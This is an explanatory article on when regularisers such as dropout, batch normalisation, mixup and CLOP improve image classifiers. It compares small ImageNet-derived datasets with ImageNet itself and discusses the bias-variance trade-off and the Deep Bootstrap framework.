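# When Regularisation Matters for Image Classifiers: Small Datasets Compared with ImageNet

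## What are the generalisation gap, the regularisers and the datasets?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "church" or "beagle". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple calculations with adjustable numbers called weights. Training tunes these weights on a collection of labelled pictures. A network with millions of weights can fit its training pictures perfectly, partly by memorising them, and still do much worse on new pictures of the same kind. This is called overfitting. A regulariser is any change to training that is meant to raise accuracy on new pictures by limiting overfitting.

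How much a regulariser helps depends heavily on the dataset. Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested their own regulariser on several image datasets. It added about nine percentage points on Imagenette, which has some 9,500 training images, and 0.15 points on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million. They conjectured that the variety of ImageNet's images makes the regulariser unnecessary. They may be right, but ImageNet differs from the small datasets in several ways, so this comparison alone cannot confirm it.

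### Training accuracy, test accuracy and the gap between them

Training accuracy is the percentage of training images that a network labels correctly, and test accuracy is the same percentage for images not used in training. The generalisation gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy, in percentage points. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) uses the term in the same sense.

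Theoretical work starts from a loss $L$, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. The risk $R(f)$ of a classifier $f$ is its average loss over the whole population of possible images, and the empirical risk $R_S(f)$ is its average loss over the training set $S$. The gap is then $R(f) - R_S(f)$. Nobody can compute $R(f)$ exactly, because nobody has the whole population, so researchers estimate it by the average loss $R_T(f)$ on a test set $T$. If the loss is simply 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the average loss equals one minus the accuracy, and

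$$R_T(f) - R_S(f) = (1 - \mathrm{Acc}_T) - (1 - \mathrm{Acc}_S) = \mathrm{Acc}_S - \mathrm{Acc}_T.$$

*Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis* (2022) makes this link explicit. The names for the quantity vary more than the formula does. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) also calls it "generalization error" and "excess risk".

The definition assumes that training and test images come from the same population. Bertoin and Rachelson also trained networks on one collection of handwritten digits, MNIST, and tested them on another, USPS. As they note, the drop in accuracy reflects both ordinary overfitting and the change of source, so it does not measure the generalisation gap alone.

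The gap can shrink because test accuracy rises or because training accuracy falls by more than test accuracy does. A network with 100% training accuracy and 75% test accuracy has a gap of 25 points. If dropout raises test accuracy to 83% and leaves training accuracy at 100%, the gap falls to 17 points and the classifier is better. If a badly chosen setting instead lowers training accuracy to 90% and test accuracy to 73%, the gap is again 17 points, but the classifier is worse than it was without a regulariser.

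Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*. They trained a network from random weights on EuroSat, a set of satellite images, with and without an L2 penalty (an extra loss term that discourages large weights). The table gives their averages over three runs, with accuracies in per cent and gaps in percentage points. The training accuracies are the published test accuracies plus the published gaps.

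| Share of the training set | L2 penalty | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | none | 99.99 | 86.73 | 13.26 |
| 30% | 0.1 | 93.04 | 88.00 | 5.04 |
| 100% | none | 99.45 | 91.98 | 7.47 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 86.67 | 85.94 | 0.73 |

With 30% of the images, the penalty raised test accuracy by a little over one point and shrank the generalisation gap by eight points, mostly because the model fit the training set less well. With all the images, the penalty almost eliminated the gap but lowered test accuracy by six points. A penalty ten times as strong took the gap on the full set slightly below zero, with a test accuracy of 66.02%. The table doesn't prove that the penalty helps when data are short, because with 5% of the images it also lowered test accuracy by about a point, and results varied a good deal between runs.

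Training and test accuracy can also move in opposite directions. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a regulariser that penalises a network when an added output layer can predict random labels attached to the training images, a sign of memorisation. On ImageNet, this narrowed the gap by lowering training accuracy and raising test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. In another experiment, the same penalty suppressed memorisation just as well, but training accuracy did not change and test accuracy fell, which widened the gap.

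If every network in a comparison reaches 100% training accuracy, the generalisation gap is 100% minus the test accuracy, so both figures rank the methods identically. Many experiments on small datasets are close to this. When training accuracy differs between methods, the methods have to be compared on test accuracy. Bertoin and Rachelson similarly warn, about their game-playing experiments, that a small gap cannot characterise a method without its absolute performance.

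Training accuracy also depends on when researchers measure it. Many training programs record it during training, while the images are distorted and parts of the network are switched off. This makes it lower than the finished network's accuracy on the original training images. A generalisation gap calculated from these records can look small, or even negative, without any change in how the network classifies new images.

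### Augmentation, dropout and batch normalisation

Data augmentation randomly alters the training images each time the network processes them, but leaves the test images unchanged. Below, "basic augmentation" means random cropping and horizontal flipping, which nearly all ImageNet training includes, and "added augmentation" means anything beyond these. One widely used added augmentation is mixup, which trains on weighted averages of two images and of their labels. For example, an image that is 70% church and 30% golf ball has a label that is 70% "church" and 30% "golf ball".

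Dropout, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced in 2012, sets randomly chosen activations (the network's intermediate values) to zero at each training step. A unit therefore cannot rely on any particular other unit being present, which *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026) describes as reduced co-adaptation. All units are active at test time.

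Batch normalisation acts on channels, the grids of activations that a layer computes, each responding to one kind of pattern. During training, it rescales each channel using the mean and variance of the current batch, the images that the network processes together. At test time, it uses stored averages. The usual reason for using it is to speed up training and make it less sensitive to the initial weights, so any reduction in overfitting is something of a side effect.

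Bertoin and Rachelson's own method, CLOP (channel-consistent local permutation), is a layer placed after the last convolutional layer, where each position in the channels summarises a region of the image. It is active only during training, when it goes through the positions in random order and, with a set probability, swaps each one with a direct neighbour, moving all channels together. This shifts the summaries slightly without changing their contents.

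None of these regularisers is a safe default. *Regularisation in neural networks* (Opperman, Bosman and Malan, 2026) compared nine regularisers on ten datasets, five of images and five of numerical records, with 15 training runs for each combination. Batch normalisation significantly improved results on three datasets, all of them image collections, and made no significant difference on the other seven. Dropout helped on two. No regulariser helped on the smallest image collection, 824 photographs of shoes. This counts against a simple rule that small datasets need regularisers, but the test set was a tenth of the photographs, or about 82 images, which is too few to reveal a modest gain reliably.

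### The datasets

Three small datasets and ImageNet carry most of the comparison.

| Dataset | Labelled training images | Test images | Classes | Training images per class | Resolution | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 10 | 500 | 96 × 96 pixels | Animals and vehicles |
| Imagenette | 9,469 | 3,925 | 10 | about 947 on average | Varies; copies with a shorter side of 320 or 160 pixels | Ten easily told classes, such as church, parachute and golf ball |
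| Imagewoof | 9,025 | 3,929 | 10 | about 903 on average | Varies; copies as for Imagenette | Ten dog breeds, such as beagle, Samoyed and dingo |
| ImageNet-1k | 1,281,167 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 732 to 1,300 | Varies | Objects, animals and scenes of many kinds |

The ImageNet totals come from ImageNet's download page, and the range per class comes from the page of ImageNet's 2017 recognition challenge. "ImageNet-1k" is the 1,000-class selection from that challenge, and "ImageNet" alone usually means this selection. It also has 100,000 test images, but nobody has publicly released the labels for these, according to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. Researchers therefore report accuracy on the 50,000 validation images, 50 per class. "Test accuracy" on Imagenette and Imagewoof also means accuracy on the validation images.

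Stanford University's dataset page, *Stanford STL-10 Image Dataset* by Coates, Lee and Ng, presents STL-10 as a benchmark for learning from unlabelled images, which is why it has so few labels. Studies of regularisation use it for a different purpose. The dataset includes 100,000 unlabelled images alongside the labelled ones. The unlabelled images cover a similar but broader range of subjects, including bears, rabbits, trains and buses, which are outside the ten labelled classes. Coates, Lee and Ng recommend learning general features from the unlabelled images, then training a classifier on 100 labelled images per class and repeating that training for each of ten predefined selections.

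In *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Coates, Lee and Ng (2011) reached 51.5% accuracy this way on STL-10 images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. The same system scored 77.9% on CIFAR-10, a comparable ten-class dataset with 5,000 training images per class, and they attributed the difference to the small number of labels in STL-10. Bertoin and Rachelson trained on all 500 labelled images per class with ordinary supervised learning, so their STL-10 figures are not comparable with results from the original procedure.

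Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, a group that teaches deep learning and publishes software for it, made Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, so that people could try out ideas quickly. Experiments on all of ImageNet take a long time, according to TensorFlow's entry for Imagenette. Howard made Imagewoof as a harder companion; Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Imagewoof* gives the counts in the table. The pair is useful for comparisons because the two datasets have nearly the same number of images, but Imagewoof's classes are far more alike. Its Australian terriers and Border terriers, for example, differ in details of coat and head, which is a much smaller difference than that between Imagenette's churches and parachutes.

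On 6 December 2019, Howard re-split both datasets into about 70% training and 30% validation images. TensorFlow's notes mark the new version "v2". Imagenette previously had 12,894 training and 500 validation images. The total of 13,394 stayed the same, but the training set shrank by more than a quarter, so scores from before and after that date should not be ranked together. Scores on the larger validation set vary less with the choice of images. For a classifier with a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error from that choice alone is about 1.8 points with 500 images, 0.6 points with 3,925, and under 0.2 points with ImageNet's 50,000. Bertoin and Rachelson label one of their tables "Imagenette2", the name of the newer version.

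All three small datasets come from ImageNet. Imagenette and Imagewoof are subsets of it, and according to TensorFlow's entry for STL-10, every image in that dataset comes from labelled ImageNet examples. The photographs are therefore of broadly the same sort, which makes the comparison with ImageNet cleaner than it would be if the small datasets were, say, medical scans.

Practitioners with little data often start from a network pretrained on ImageNet. But ImageNet has only 500 public validation images for any ten classes, so at least 3,425 of Imagenette's 3,925 validation images must come from ImageNet's training set, and a pretrained network would already have been trained on them. Experiments on these datasets are therefore informative about overfitting only if the network starts from random weights.

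ImageNet has about 135 times as many training images as Imagenette but only about a third more per class, which matters when separating the variety of a dataset from its size.

Resolution has a smaller but still noticeable effect. Networks usually train on images resized to a fixed square, and the result depends on which copy is resized. A fast.ai forum post, *[Imagenette] The effect of resizing twice*, compared 128-pixel Imagewoof images made from the full-size photographs with ones made from the 160-pixel copies. After five epochs, or passes through the training set, accuracy was 63.89% with the full-size originals and 61.25% with the 160-pixel copies, averaged over 20 runs. After 20 epochs the difference was 1.5 points, averaged over only three runs. Some regularisers add no more than that, so a gain is easier to trust when the accuracies with and without the regulariser come from the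 same study and the same image files.

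## What do train and test accuracies show on STL-10, Imagewoof and Imagenette?

For each of the three small datasets (STL-10, Imagewoof and Imagenette), Bertoin and Rachelson trained networks with and without a regulariser on the same images for the same number of epochs. They had designed CLOP for game-playing agents and wanted to know whether it also helps ordinary classifiers. Dropout, batch normalisation and CLOP each raised test accuracy by about 4 to 21 percentage points on the small datasets, but CLOP made almost no difference on ImageNet.

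### Networks and training

All the networks belong to the VGG family, a plain design that Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman introduced in 2014. A VGG network starts with convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image and record where each filter's pattern occurs. It ends with dense layers, in which every input connects to every output, and these use the records to predict the image's class. The number in a network's name is how many layers with weights it has. Bertoin and Rachelson used VGG9 for STL-10, VGG11 for Imagewoof and Imagenette, and VGG16 for ImageNet.

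Every network trained for 90 epochs with Adam, which adapts the size of each weight's adjustments separately. The learning rate, which scales all the adjustments, started at 0.0005 and fell along a cosine curve. All runs used random horizontal flips, so "no regulariser" below means flips only. Each experiment on the small datasets ran ten times.

The experiments compared a plain network with four others. One had dropout in the dense layers, one had batch normalisation between the convolutions, one had a CLOP layer and no dropout, and one was trained with mixup.

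These networks are very large for such small datasets. The *Models and pre-trained weights* page of PyTorch, the software library used in the experiments, lists 132.9 million parameters for VGG11 with 1,000 classes. With ten classes it has about 129 million, or roughly 13,600 for every training image in Imagenette. About 80% of them are in the first dense layer, immediately after the point where CLOP acts.

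### How the CLOP layer works

In PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.vgg*, the last feature maps enter the first dense layer as a 7 × 7 grid, with 512 numbers, one per channel, summarising the region at each position. The dense layer has separate weights for each position, so what it learns about a golf ball in the centre does not automatically apply one position to the left. It can also memorise a training image by its exact layout.

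For each training batch, CLOP goes through these positions in random order. At each one, it picks a direct neighbour at random and swaps the contents of the two with probability α.

Suppose a two-by-two grid has a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row. If the top-left position comes first and swaps with its right-hand neighbour, the top row becomes b, a. If the bottom-right position comes next and swaps with the one above it, the rows become b, d and c, a. If the remaining two positions do not swap, a has moved diagonally across the grid in two steps. On a larger grid, contents occasionally travel further, but most end up close to where they started. The published pseudo-code applies each swap to the whole batch, so it rearranges every image in a batch in the same way.

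The method assumes that a small shift of an object, such as a church moving slightly to the left, rarely changes the correct label. Because the contents of one position often reappear at a neighbouring one, the dense layer does best with weights that give similar outputs for neighbouring positions. Moving all channels together matters because one channel may register a golf ball as "white" and another as "round". If the channels moved separately, the "white" signal could land on the position of the grass instead of the ball.

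Bertoin and Rachelson tested these design choices only on games. Agents did worse when swaps could reach across the whole grid or when channels moved separately, but still better than agents without a regulariser. CLOP also worked best after the last convolutional layer. Bertoin and Rachelson list α for each game, between 0.3 and 0.8, but give no value for the image classifiers. CLOP added almost no running time. One pass of Imagenette through the network took 41.7 seconds with CLOP and 41.6 without, compared with 54.1 seconds when they rotated the input images instead.

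### Accuracy on the three small datasets

The table gives the accuracies, in per cent, that Bertoin and Rachelson report. The number after each ± is the spread between runs, presumably the standard deviation.

| Regulariser | STL-10, training | STL-10, test | Imagewoof, training | Imagewoof, test | Imagenette, training | Imagenette, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 ± 0.0 | 66.8 ± 1.4 | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 51.2 ± 1.2 | 100 ± 0.0 | 74.7 ± 0.7 |
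| Dropout | 100 ± 0.0 | 70.6 ± 1.4 | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 63.2 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 0.0 | 81.4 ± 0.5 |
| Batch normalisation | 100 ± 0.0 | 70.7 ± 0.6 | 99.3 ± 0.5 | 72.1 ± 1.6 | 100 ± 0.0 | 82.4 ± 0.4 |
| CLOP | 100 ± 0.0 | 72.4 ± 0.6 | 100 ± 0.0 | 71.9 ± 1.6 | 100 ± 0.0 | 83.8 ± 0.6 |
| Mixup | 99.9 ± 0.0 | 65.1 ± 3.6 | 46.1 ± 46.0 | 25.1 ± 19.2 | 100 ± 0.0 | 76.6 ± 0.9 |

Every training accuracy is above 99%, except with mixup on Imagewoof. These accuracies were probably measured on the original images, because the mixup networks reach 100% on Imagenette, which would hardly be possible on blended images. On Imagewoof, the plain network and the one with CLOP both fit practically every training image, yet their test accuracies differ by more than 20 points. The regularisers hardly changed how many training images the networks fit, so they must have changed how the networks fit them.

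A gain in points is hard to compare between datasets on which the plain networks do very differently. The share of errors that a regulariser removes is easier to compare. If $A_0$ is the test accuracy of the plain network and $A_1$ that of the regularised one, both in per cent, the share is

$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{100 - A_0}.$$

On Imagewoof, for example, the plain network got 48.8% of test images wrong. Batch normalisation raised test accuracy by 20.9 points, removing 43% of those errors. The next table gives the share of errors removed and the generalisation gap in percentage points. A negative share means that errors increased.

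| Regulariser | STL-10, gap | STL-10, errors removed | Imagewoof, gap | Imagewoof, errors removed | Imagenette, gap | Imagenette, errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2 | – | 48.7 | – | 25.3 | – |
| Dropout | 29.4 | 11% | 36.7 | 25% | 18.6 | 26% |
| Batch normalisation | 29.3 | 12% | 27.2 | 43% | 17.6 | 30% |
| CLOP | 27.6 | 17% | 28.1 | 42% | 16.2 | 36% |
| Mixup | 34.8 | −5% | 21.0 | −53% | 23.4 | 8% |

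STL-10 has the fewest images, 5,000 compared with more than 9,000 in each of the other datasets, but it gained least from each of dropout, batch normalisation and CLOP. If a regulariser's value depended only on a shortage of images, STL-10 should have gained most. However, STL-10 also had a shallower network and smaller images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size. Bertoin and Rachelson attribute their VGG9 network to PyTorch, but PyTorch lists only VGG networks with 11, 13, 16 and 19 layers, so they must have adapted one or built their own.

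Imagewoof and Imagenette make a better comparison because they are nearly equal in size and the experiments on both used VGG11. Dropout removed about a quarter of the errors on each. Batch normalisation and CLOP removed a larger share of the errors on Imagewoof than on Imagenette. Imagewoof's classes are much more alike, so this difference is relevant to whether the variety in a dataset affects how much regularisation helps.

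Bertoin and Rachelson write that CLOP contributed most to closing the generalisation gap on these datasets. That holds for STL-10 and Imagenette, where CLOP beat batch normalisation by 1.7 and 1.4 points of test accuracy. With ten runs per method, the standard error of each difference is below 0.3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain either. On Imagewoof, batch normalisation had 0.2 points higher test accuracy and a smaller gap, but the standard error of the accuracy difference is about 0.7 points, so the two methods tied. The smaller gap is also partly due to batch normalisation's slightly lower training accuracy.

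### Why mixup did so badly

A training accuracy of 46.1 ± 46.0 almost certainly means that some runs failed to train, though the individual results are not published. Ten runs would give about this result if four reached nearly 100% and six never got beyond guessing, which is right 10% of the time with ten classes. The test figures fit the same split if the four successful runs averaged about 48%. The 21.0-point gap in the table is therefore an average over two quite different outcomes, not evidence that mixup limited overfitting.

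Even the successful runs would then have done slightly worse than the plain network's 51.2%. On STL-10, mixup lowers accuracy by 1.7 points, which is within the noise. On Imagenette, it raises accuracy by 1.9 points, a real but modest gain.

Mixup has done much better on small images elsewhere. In *mixup*, the paper that introduced the method, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) trained a ResNet-18 (an 18-layer network with shortcuts that carry information past some layers) for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Both datasets have 50,000 training images, and CIFAR-100 has 500 per class, the same as STL-10. Mixup cut the test error from 5.6% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.6% to 21.1% on CIFAR-100. It therefore removed 25% and 18% of the errors, well above anything it achieved with VGG. Zhang and colleagues do not specify the basic augmentation they used, which could explain part of the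 difference.

Training length may matter too. Howard advises on the *Imagenette* page that augmentation such as mixup tends to help only in runs of 80 epochs or more, and 90 epochs is barely past that. Bertoin and Rachelson also do not report how strong they set mixup to be. Zhang and colleagues found on ImageNet that too strong a setting makes networks underfit, meaning they fail to learn even the training images well. The VGG results are therefore weak evidence about mixup on small datasets in general.

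### The ImageNet result and the conjecture

On ImageNet, VGG16 reached a test accuracy of 71.6% without CLOP and 71.75% with it. The difference is 75 of the 50,000 test images, or about 0.5% of the errors. Bertoin and Rachelson call the improvement negligible and compare it with published gains of 0.2 to 0.6 points for mixup. They conjecture that the "sample variety and diversity" of ImageNet "cancels the need for data augmentation altogether".

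To check this, they tested STL-10 and Imagewoof, datasets "with less variety in the images and less data", and added results for Imagenette. CLOP helped on all three, and they concluded that it is beneficial when data are scarce. But variety and quantity both fell in this comparison, so either could explain the results. Separating their effects would require varying one while holding the other fixed.

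The conjecture is also broader than the experiment supports. CLOP is an unusual form of augmentation, applied to feature maps instead of images, so its failure to help is weak evidence about colour changes or mixup. The experiment also cannot show whether ImageNet training needs basic augmentation, because the networks with and without CLOP both trained on randomly flipped images.

### Weak points in the comparison

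The ImageNet baseline may already have included a regulariser. By default, PyTorch's VGG networks apply dropout to half the activations after each of the first two dense layers. On the small datasets, Bertoin and Rachelson report results for the plain network and the one with dropout separately. For ImageNet they report only "without CLOP" and "with CLOP", and they say they removed the dropout layers when they tested CLOP. Their baseline of 71.6% also matches the 71.592% that PyTorch lists for its pretrained VGG16. The match could be a coincidence, or they could have used the published network or its score as the baseline.

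If the ImageNet baseline used dropout, the ImageNet figure measures CLOP against dropout, and the small datasets need the same comparison. CLOP beat dropout by 1.8 points on STL-10, 8.7 on Imagewoof and 2.4 on Imagenette, compared with 5.6, 20.7 and 9.1 points over the plain network. The contrast with ImageNet would remain, but it would shrink by more than two thirds on STL-10 and Imagenette.

Training accuracy on ImageNet is also missing, so nobody can calculate the generalisation gap. If VGG16 labelled 80% of the training images correctly, the gap was only about 8 points, and CLOP had little overfitting to remove. If it labelled 99% correctly, the gap was about 27 points, larger than the plain network's gap on Imagenette, and anyone defending the conjecture would have to explain why CLOP did not reduce it. The first case would also suggest that the network's capacity and the length of training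 affected the result, since further constraint does little for a network that cannot fit its training set.

Bertoin and Rachelson also don't say how many times they repeated the ImageNet experiment, though they do for the small datasets, and they report no spread. If exactly one of the two VGG16 networks were right on a tenth of the test images, the choice of test images alone would give the difference a standard error of about 0.14 points, nearly as large as the gain itself. The true effect of CLOP on ImageNet could be slightly negative, zero, or a few tenths of a point. Any of these would be far below the gains on the small datasets, so the contrast would remain.

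Repeating the ImageNet run would take some guesswork. The appendix gives VGG16 an output layer for ten classes, evidently a mistake carried over from the small datasets. The instructions for the code released with *CLOP* (Bertoin and Rachelson, 2021) list options for handwritten digits, STL-10 and Imagenette, but none for Imagewoof or ImageNet.

The mixup gains quoted for ImageNet come from Zhang and colleagues, who used different networks and more kinds of basic augmentation. They trained ResNets and a related design, ResNeXt, which reached 76 to 80% accuracy without mixup, and they used random crops and changes of scale and shape as well as flips. The gains of 0.2 to 0.6 points also apply only to training for 90 epochs. With 200 epochs, the gain rose from 0.2 to 1.5 points for ResNet-50, from 0.6 to 1.2 for ResNet-101 and from 0.5 to 1.2 for a ResNeXt-101. Without mixup, ResNet-50 did not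 benefit from the longer training.

*Mixup Without Hesitation* (2021) found similar results with ResNet-50. After 200 epochs, the plain network reached 76.4%, and mixup reached 77.1% and 77.8% in two settings. After 100 epochs, the same two settings reached 76.7% and 76.2%. The short and long runs used the same ImageNet images, so the variety of the images alone cannot determine how much an added augmentation helps. A gain of 1.5 points is much smaller than those on Imagewoof, but it is ten times the gain that prompted the conjecture.

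Bertoin and Rachelson used the same learning rate, schedule and number of epochs for all four datasets, and they describe no search for better settings. Because the datasets differ in size, 90 epochs meant processing 450,000 images on STL-10, about 850,000 on Imagenette and 115 million on ImageNet. The settings may also have suited some methods better than others, as the failed mixup runs suggest.

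Other networks do far better than VGG11 on the same small datasets. The best 80-epoch entries on Howard's *Imagenette* page, all single runs, reach 93.6 to 94.9% on Imagenette and 87.8 to 90.5% on Imagewoof, depending on image size. The best VGG11 results are 83.8% and 72.1%. Even the five-epoch entries for 128-pixel images, at 87.4% and 76.6%, beat every VGG11 trained for 90 epochs. The regularisers may therefore have partly corrected for a poor match between VGG11, its settings and so little data.

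The most obvious flaw remains that the comparison uses different networks on different datasets, but PyTorch's published scores allow a partial check. On ImageNet, its VGG11 scores 69.02% without batch normalisation and 70.37% with it, a gain of 1.35 points that removes about 4% of the errors. On Imagenette and Imagewoof, batch normalisation removed 30% and 43% of a VGG11's errors. The ImageNet networks probably used dropout in both versions, which would have left fewer errors for batch normalisation to correct. But on Imagenette, dropout alone removed only about a quarter of the errors, so it is unlikely to account for the whole difference. Batch normalisation thus also appears to help much less on ImageNet than on the small datasets, even with the same architecture. For VGG16, it added 1.8 points on ImageNet, about twelve times as much as CLOP did, so the size of the benefit on ImageNet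 depends heavily on the method.

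## Why should a regulariser be worth less as the dataset grows?

CLOP removed a much larger share of the errors on the three small datasets than on ImageNet. Dataset size alone could produce this difference. A regulariser helps keep a model from fitting patterns that appear in the training data by chance, and these patterns weaken as the dataset grows. For simple estimates, a short calculation gives the exact size of the effect. Deep networks complicate the calculation, mainly because they train on the same images many times.

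### Bias and variance

Suppose someone estimates a number θ from n measurements, each equal to θ plus random noise with mean zero and variance σ². The obvious estimate is the average of the measurements, which would be slightly different for a new set of measurements. The variance of an estimate describes how much it scatters over such repetitions, and its bias is the difference between its mean over the repetitions and the true value. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. The average has no bias and a variance of σ²/n.

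Multiplying the average by a factor c between 0 and 1 shrinks it towards zero. The expected squared error becomes

$$(1-c)^2\theta^2 + c^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The first term is the squared bias, which grows as c falls, and the second is the variance, which shrinks. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives the best factor and the error that remains:

$$c^* = \frac{\theta^2}{\theta^2 + \sigma^2/n}, \qquad \text{error} = \frac{\theta^2\,\sigma^2/n}{\theta^2 + \sigma^2/n}.$$

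The table uses a noise variance of 100 and a squared signal θ² of 1. Its last column gives the best penalty, explained below.

| Measurements | Error of plain average | Error with best shrinkage | Share of error removed | Best penalty per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0.67 | 67% | 2 |
| 500 | 0.2 | 0.167 | 17% | 0.2 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 | 0.001996 | 0.2% | 0.002 |

With 50 measurements, the best factor is one third. It adds a squared bias of 0.44 but cuts the variance from 2 to 0.22. With 50,000 measurements, shrinkage reduces the expected squared error by only about 0.000004. Once n is large, ten times as much data makes this reduction about a hundred times smaller. In practice nobody knows θ², so people have to choose the factor from experience with similar problems or by trying several values on held-out data.

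A penalty on large values has the same effect as shrinkage. The number a that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-a)^2+\lambda a^2$$

is the average of the measurements $y_i$ divided by 1 + λ. The best λ is therefore σ²/(nθ²), or 100/n in the example, so it falls as 1/n. In simple models, dropout also amounts to a penalty of roughly this kind.

Keeping the penalty fixed as the dataset grows hurts performance. A λ of 2 is ideal for 50 measurements, but with 50,000 it produces an error of 0.44, more than 200 times the error of the plain average. Similarly, a fixed L2 penalty helped the EuroSat networks when they were trained on 30% of the images but hurt them when they were trained on the full set.

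### From one number to many weights

The 1/n rule also holds for some models with many weights. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, studied linear regression with d independent inputs of equal variance. They proved that the best penalty on the summed loss is dσ²/‖β‖², where ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared true weights. This value doesn't depend on n, so the best penalty on the average loss falls as 1/n.

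*Optimal ridge regularization revisited* (2026) reports simulations that agree. The formula gave a penalty at or near the optimum for 20, 100 and 500 examples when it used the true noise and signal, but the penalties were far too weak when the signal was estimated from the data. The rule has exceptions. According to *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024), the best penalty can be zero or negative in some models with more weights than examples.

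Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. In *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset*, Wang and Aitchison (2024) measured the best weight decay for a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (a network that relates patches of an image to one another). They trained both on random subsets of ImageNet, ranging from 80 images per class to the full 1.28 million images, with each image reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. The best weight decay fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training images.

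Their explanation relies on the number of training steps rather than on shrinkage. A larger dataset means more steps per epoch, so each step needs less decay to give the same total per epoch. The result is useful for setting weight decay, but a lower optimal value does not by itself mean that weight decay improves accuracy less.

### What the example leaves out

Shrinkage helps in the example by fitting the measurements less closely. CLOP did not work this way in Bertoin and Rachelson's VGG networks, which still fitted practically every training image.

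The example also uses each measurement only once, while a network goes through its images 90 times. Averaging the same 50 measurements again would change nothing, but the network keeps changing with repeated passes, and later passes may help it less than earlier ones.

Finally, shrinking towards zero is only a precaution, but some regularisers encode true facts, such as that a mirrored image of a church still shows a church. Suppose that two unknown numbers are equal and that each is measured n times. Pooling the measurements halves the variance and adds no bias, so the error falls from 2 to 1 with 50 measurements of each number, and from 0.002 to 0.001 with 50,000. The absolute gain still shrinks as data accumulate, but pooling always removes half of the error.

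Giving a network a true fact can therefore still help on a large dataset if the network doesn't learn that fact from the data. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) found that, for networks that predict the forces on atoms, the advantage of building in the relevant symmetries over using augmentation grew with the amount of computation. CLOP removed a much smaller share of errors on ImageNet than on the small datasets, so it behaved more like caution than like a fact that the network still lacked.

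### The Deep Bootstrap framework

Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, proposed a way to deal with repeated images. They compared an ordinary network, $f_t$, after t training steps with an identical network, $f_t^{\text{fresh}}$, that takes the same number of steps but never sees an image twice. The test error of the ordinary network is then

$$\text{TestError}(f_t) = \text{TestError}(f_t^{\text{fresh}}) + \left[\text{TestError}(f_t) - \text{TestError}(f_t^{\text{fresh}})\right].$$

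The first term measures how fast the network learns when data are unlimited. The term in brackets, called the bootstrap error, measures how much error reusing images adds. Neither term includes training error, so this split, unlike the generalisation gap, remains informative even when a network fits every training image.

To measure both terms, they trained one copy of each network for 100 epochs on 50,000 images and another for a single pass through 5 million. CIFAR-10 has far too few images for this, so they built CIFAR-5m, a set of 6 million synthetic images. An image generator trained on CIFAR-10 produced the images, and a classifier with 98.5% accuracy labelled them. They resemble the originals closely enough that a network trained on 50,000 of them reached 91.2% accuracy on the real CIFAR-10 test set.

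They stopped both copies when the ordinary network's training error reached 1%, or after 100 epochs if that came first. The ordinary network barely changes after its error reaches 1%, while the network with fresh images continues to improve. Their main measure was soft error, one minus the probability the network assigns to the correct class.

Reusing images did little harm. Across 500 randomly chosen convolutional networks, with 70,000 to 5.5 million weights, the copy that reused images often finished within three percentage points of the copy trained on fresh ones, which had seen 100 times as many different images. The result was similar for real photographs, where the task was to tell ImageNet's hunting dogs from its birds. The networks that reused images trained on 10,000 photographs for 120 epochs. Only 155,000 were available for the comparison, so the "fresh" networks went through them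 up to eight times, with new random crops and flips each time.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that more data helps mainly because the network keeps improving for longer. It fits a small training set quickly and then stops improving, but takes longer to fit a larger one. Reusing training examples does little harm, and that harm also shrinks as the dataset grows, but this matters less.

Augmentation worked in much the same way. For a ResNet-18 with 50,000 images, random cropping and flipping hardly changed how the network learned from fresh images. They made the network take longer to fit its training set, and typically also reduced the harm from reusing images.

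When every image was new, augmentation made little difference to a VGG network and a ResNet, but it clearly harmed AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and a multilayer perceptron, a network made only of dense layers. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that the VGG and ResNet designs tolerate shifts because they pool information from the whole image before the final layer. AlexNet and the perceptron do not, so for them cropped images may effectively come from a different distribution. PyTorch's VGG11 passes a 7 × 7 grid of positions to its dense layers, so it may be closer to AlexNet in this respect.

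The fresh-image test supports the idea that basic augmentation loses its value when data are unlimited, but it used small, synthetic images and did not include mixup or other added augmentations.

### How general is the small cost of reuse?

Ghosh, Mei and Yu (2021) proved in *The Three Stages of Learning Dynamics in High-dimensional Kernel Methods* that the same pattern occurs in kernel methods, which are simpler models that behave like very wide networks under certain conditions. Training error, test error and the error with unlimited data first fall together. Training error then drops to zero while the other two stay close to each other. The error with unlimited data falls below the test error only later.

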